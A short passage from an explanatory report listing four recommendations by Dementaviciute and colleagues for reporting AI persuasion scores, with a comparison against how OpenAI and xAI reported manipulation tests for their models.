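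### What to report with a persuasion score

Dementaviciute and colleagues make four recommendations to anyone who tests how persuasive a model is:

- Use several tasks that match the risk in question, and say with each score what the model had to do.
- Report refusals, including indirect ones such as corrections, separately from success.
- Report how closely the scores follow general capability in the same models.
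- Use more than one judge or persuadee where possible, and check the results against human judgements.

Few of the developers' reports described so far would meet all four. OpenAI reported two manipulation games for GPT-4.5, both against GPT-4o. xAI based its conclusion about Grok 4.20 on one game against one other model.

The advice to report capability is useful for claims about writing as well as safety. Suppose a model ranks third out of fifteen at rewriting texts. That is about what one would expect if it also ranks third in general capability, but if it ranks tenth, its developer has some reason to say it is unusually good at persuasive writing, at least as measured by the scoring program.
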